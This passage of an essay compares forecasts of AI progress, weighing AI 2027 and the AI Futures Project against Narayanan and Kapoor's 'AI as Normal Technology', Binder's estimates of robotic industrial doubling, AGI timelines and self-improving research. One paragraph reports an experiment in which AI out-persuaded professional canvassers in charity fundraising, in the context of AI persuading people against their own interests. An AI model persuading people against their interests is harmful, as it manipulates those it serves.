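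AI Futures Project also argues that the boldest users set the pace, regardless of what cautious hospitals do. This matters for small groups, since ten people can change how they work in a day. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while AI as Normal Technology cites a medical association's survey in which about 12% had used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Results that far apart must depend heavily on who was surveyed and what counted as use. Both are also too old to show how doctors use AI now.

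Binder argues that physical industry could be automated quickly. Using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, he estimates that output would double about once a year if robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made. Today, extra factories would stand empty for lack of workers, but this economy could build robots to staff them. *The Industrial Explosion* gives a similar doubling time for robots. It also expects an earlier stage in which AI directs human labourers, which could multiply physical output by ten within a few years.

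Binder expects the build-out to start slowly, because robots and the machine tools to make them will be scarce at first. Once AI can do all human cognitive work, he expects total production to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This argument applies to tasks that a retrained worker can do, but not to licences or votes, because retraining workers doesn't give them the authority to issue a banking licence, for example.

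He thinks regulation will slow the build-out but can't stop it, because a country that allows the robots will soon be much richer than one that doesn't. That may be true of countries, but a small outsider group that moves abroad still needs its new host's permission, which the host can withdraw, as Honduras did with Próspera. The argument fits insiders better, since a government that wants robots can permit them itself.

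The two camps disagree more about how anyone could build very capable AI than about what it would do. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with three *AI 2027* authors to list what they agree on. *AI 2027* is the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast AI progress. The article defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as the best humans. All five expect AI to spread gradually, like earlier technologies, before strong AGI arrives. They also agree that the world would change abruptly if somebody built and deployed strong AGI within a decade.

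*AI 2027* argues that developers can build such AI in the laboratory, mostly by automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think it has to learn from use in the real world, so the pace of adoption also limits how fast it can improve. If *AI 2027* is right, the shortage of physical labour could disappear within several years of a breakthrough that outsiders might not see coming. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, anyone could watch the shortage shrink one industry at a time. Both sides say they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still sometimes failed to book a flight in 2029, so a small group may need people to check the AI's work for some years.

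In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a forecast of the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" and say he has conceded that its predictions about society were mostly wrong. That is a reason to trust him more on what AI will be able to do than on how soon institutions will change. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors' median years for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November they had moved these to 2030, 2035 and 2033.

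Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised three times as much extra money for charity as professional canvassers did. Giving away a few pence is only mildly against one's own interest, but the result counts against the prediction.

All five also thought that AI wouldn't be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. That looks doubtful, because Binder reports that AI has begun to produce original proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics. Proofs don't require experiments, so this doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the physical world limits the pace of progress. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. METR found that AI has already sped up progress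 at Anthropic, which is a step in that direction, though people there still do part of the research.
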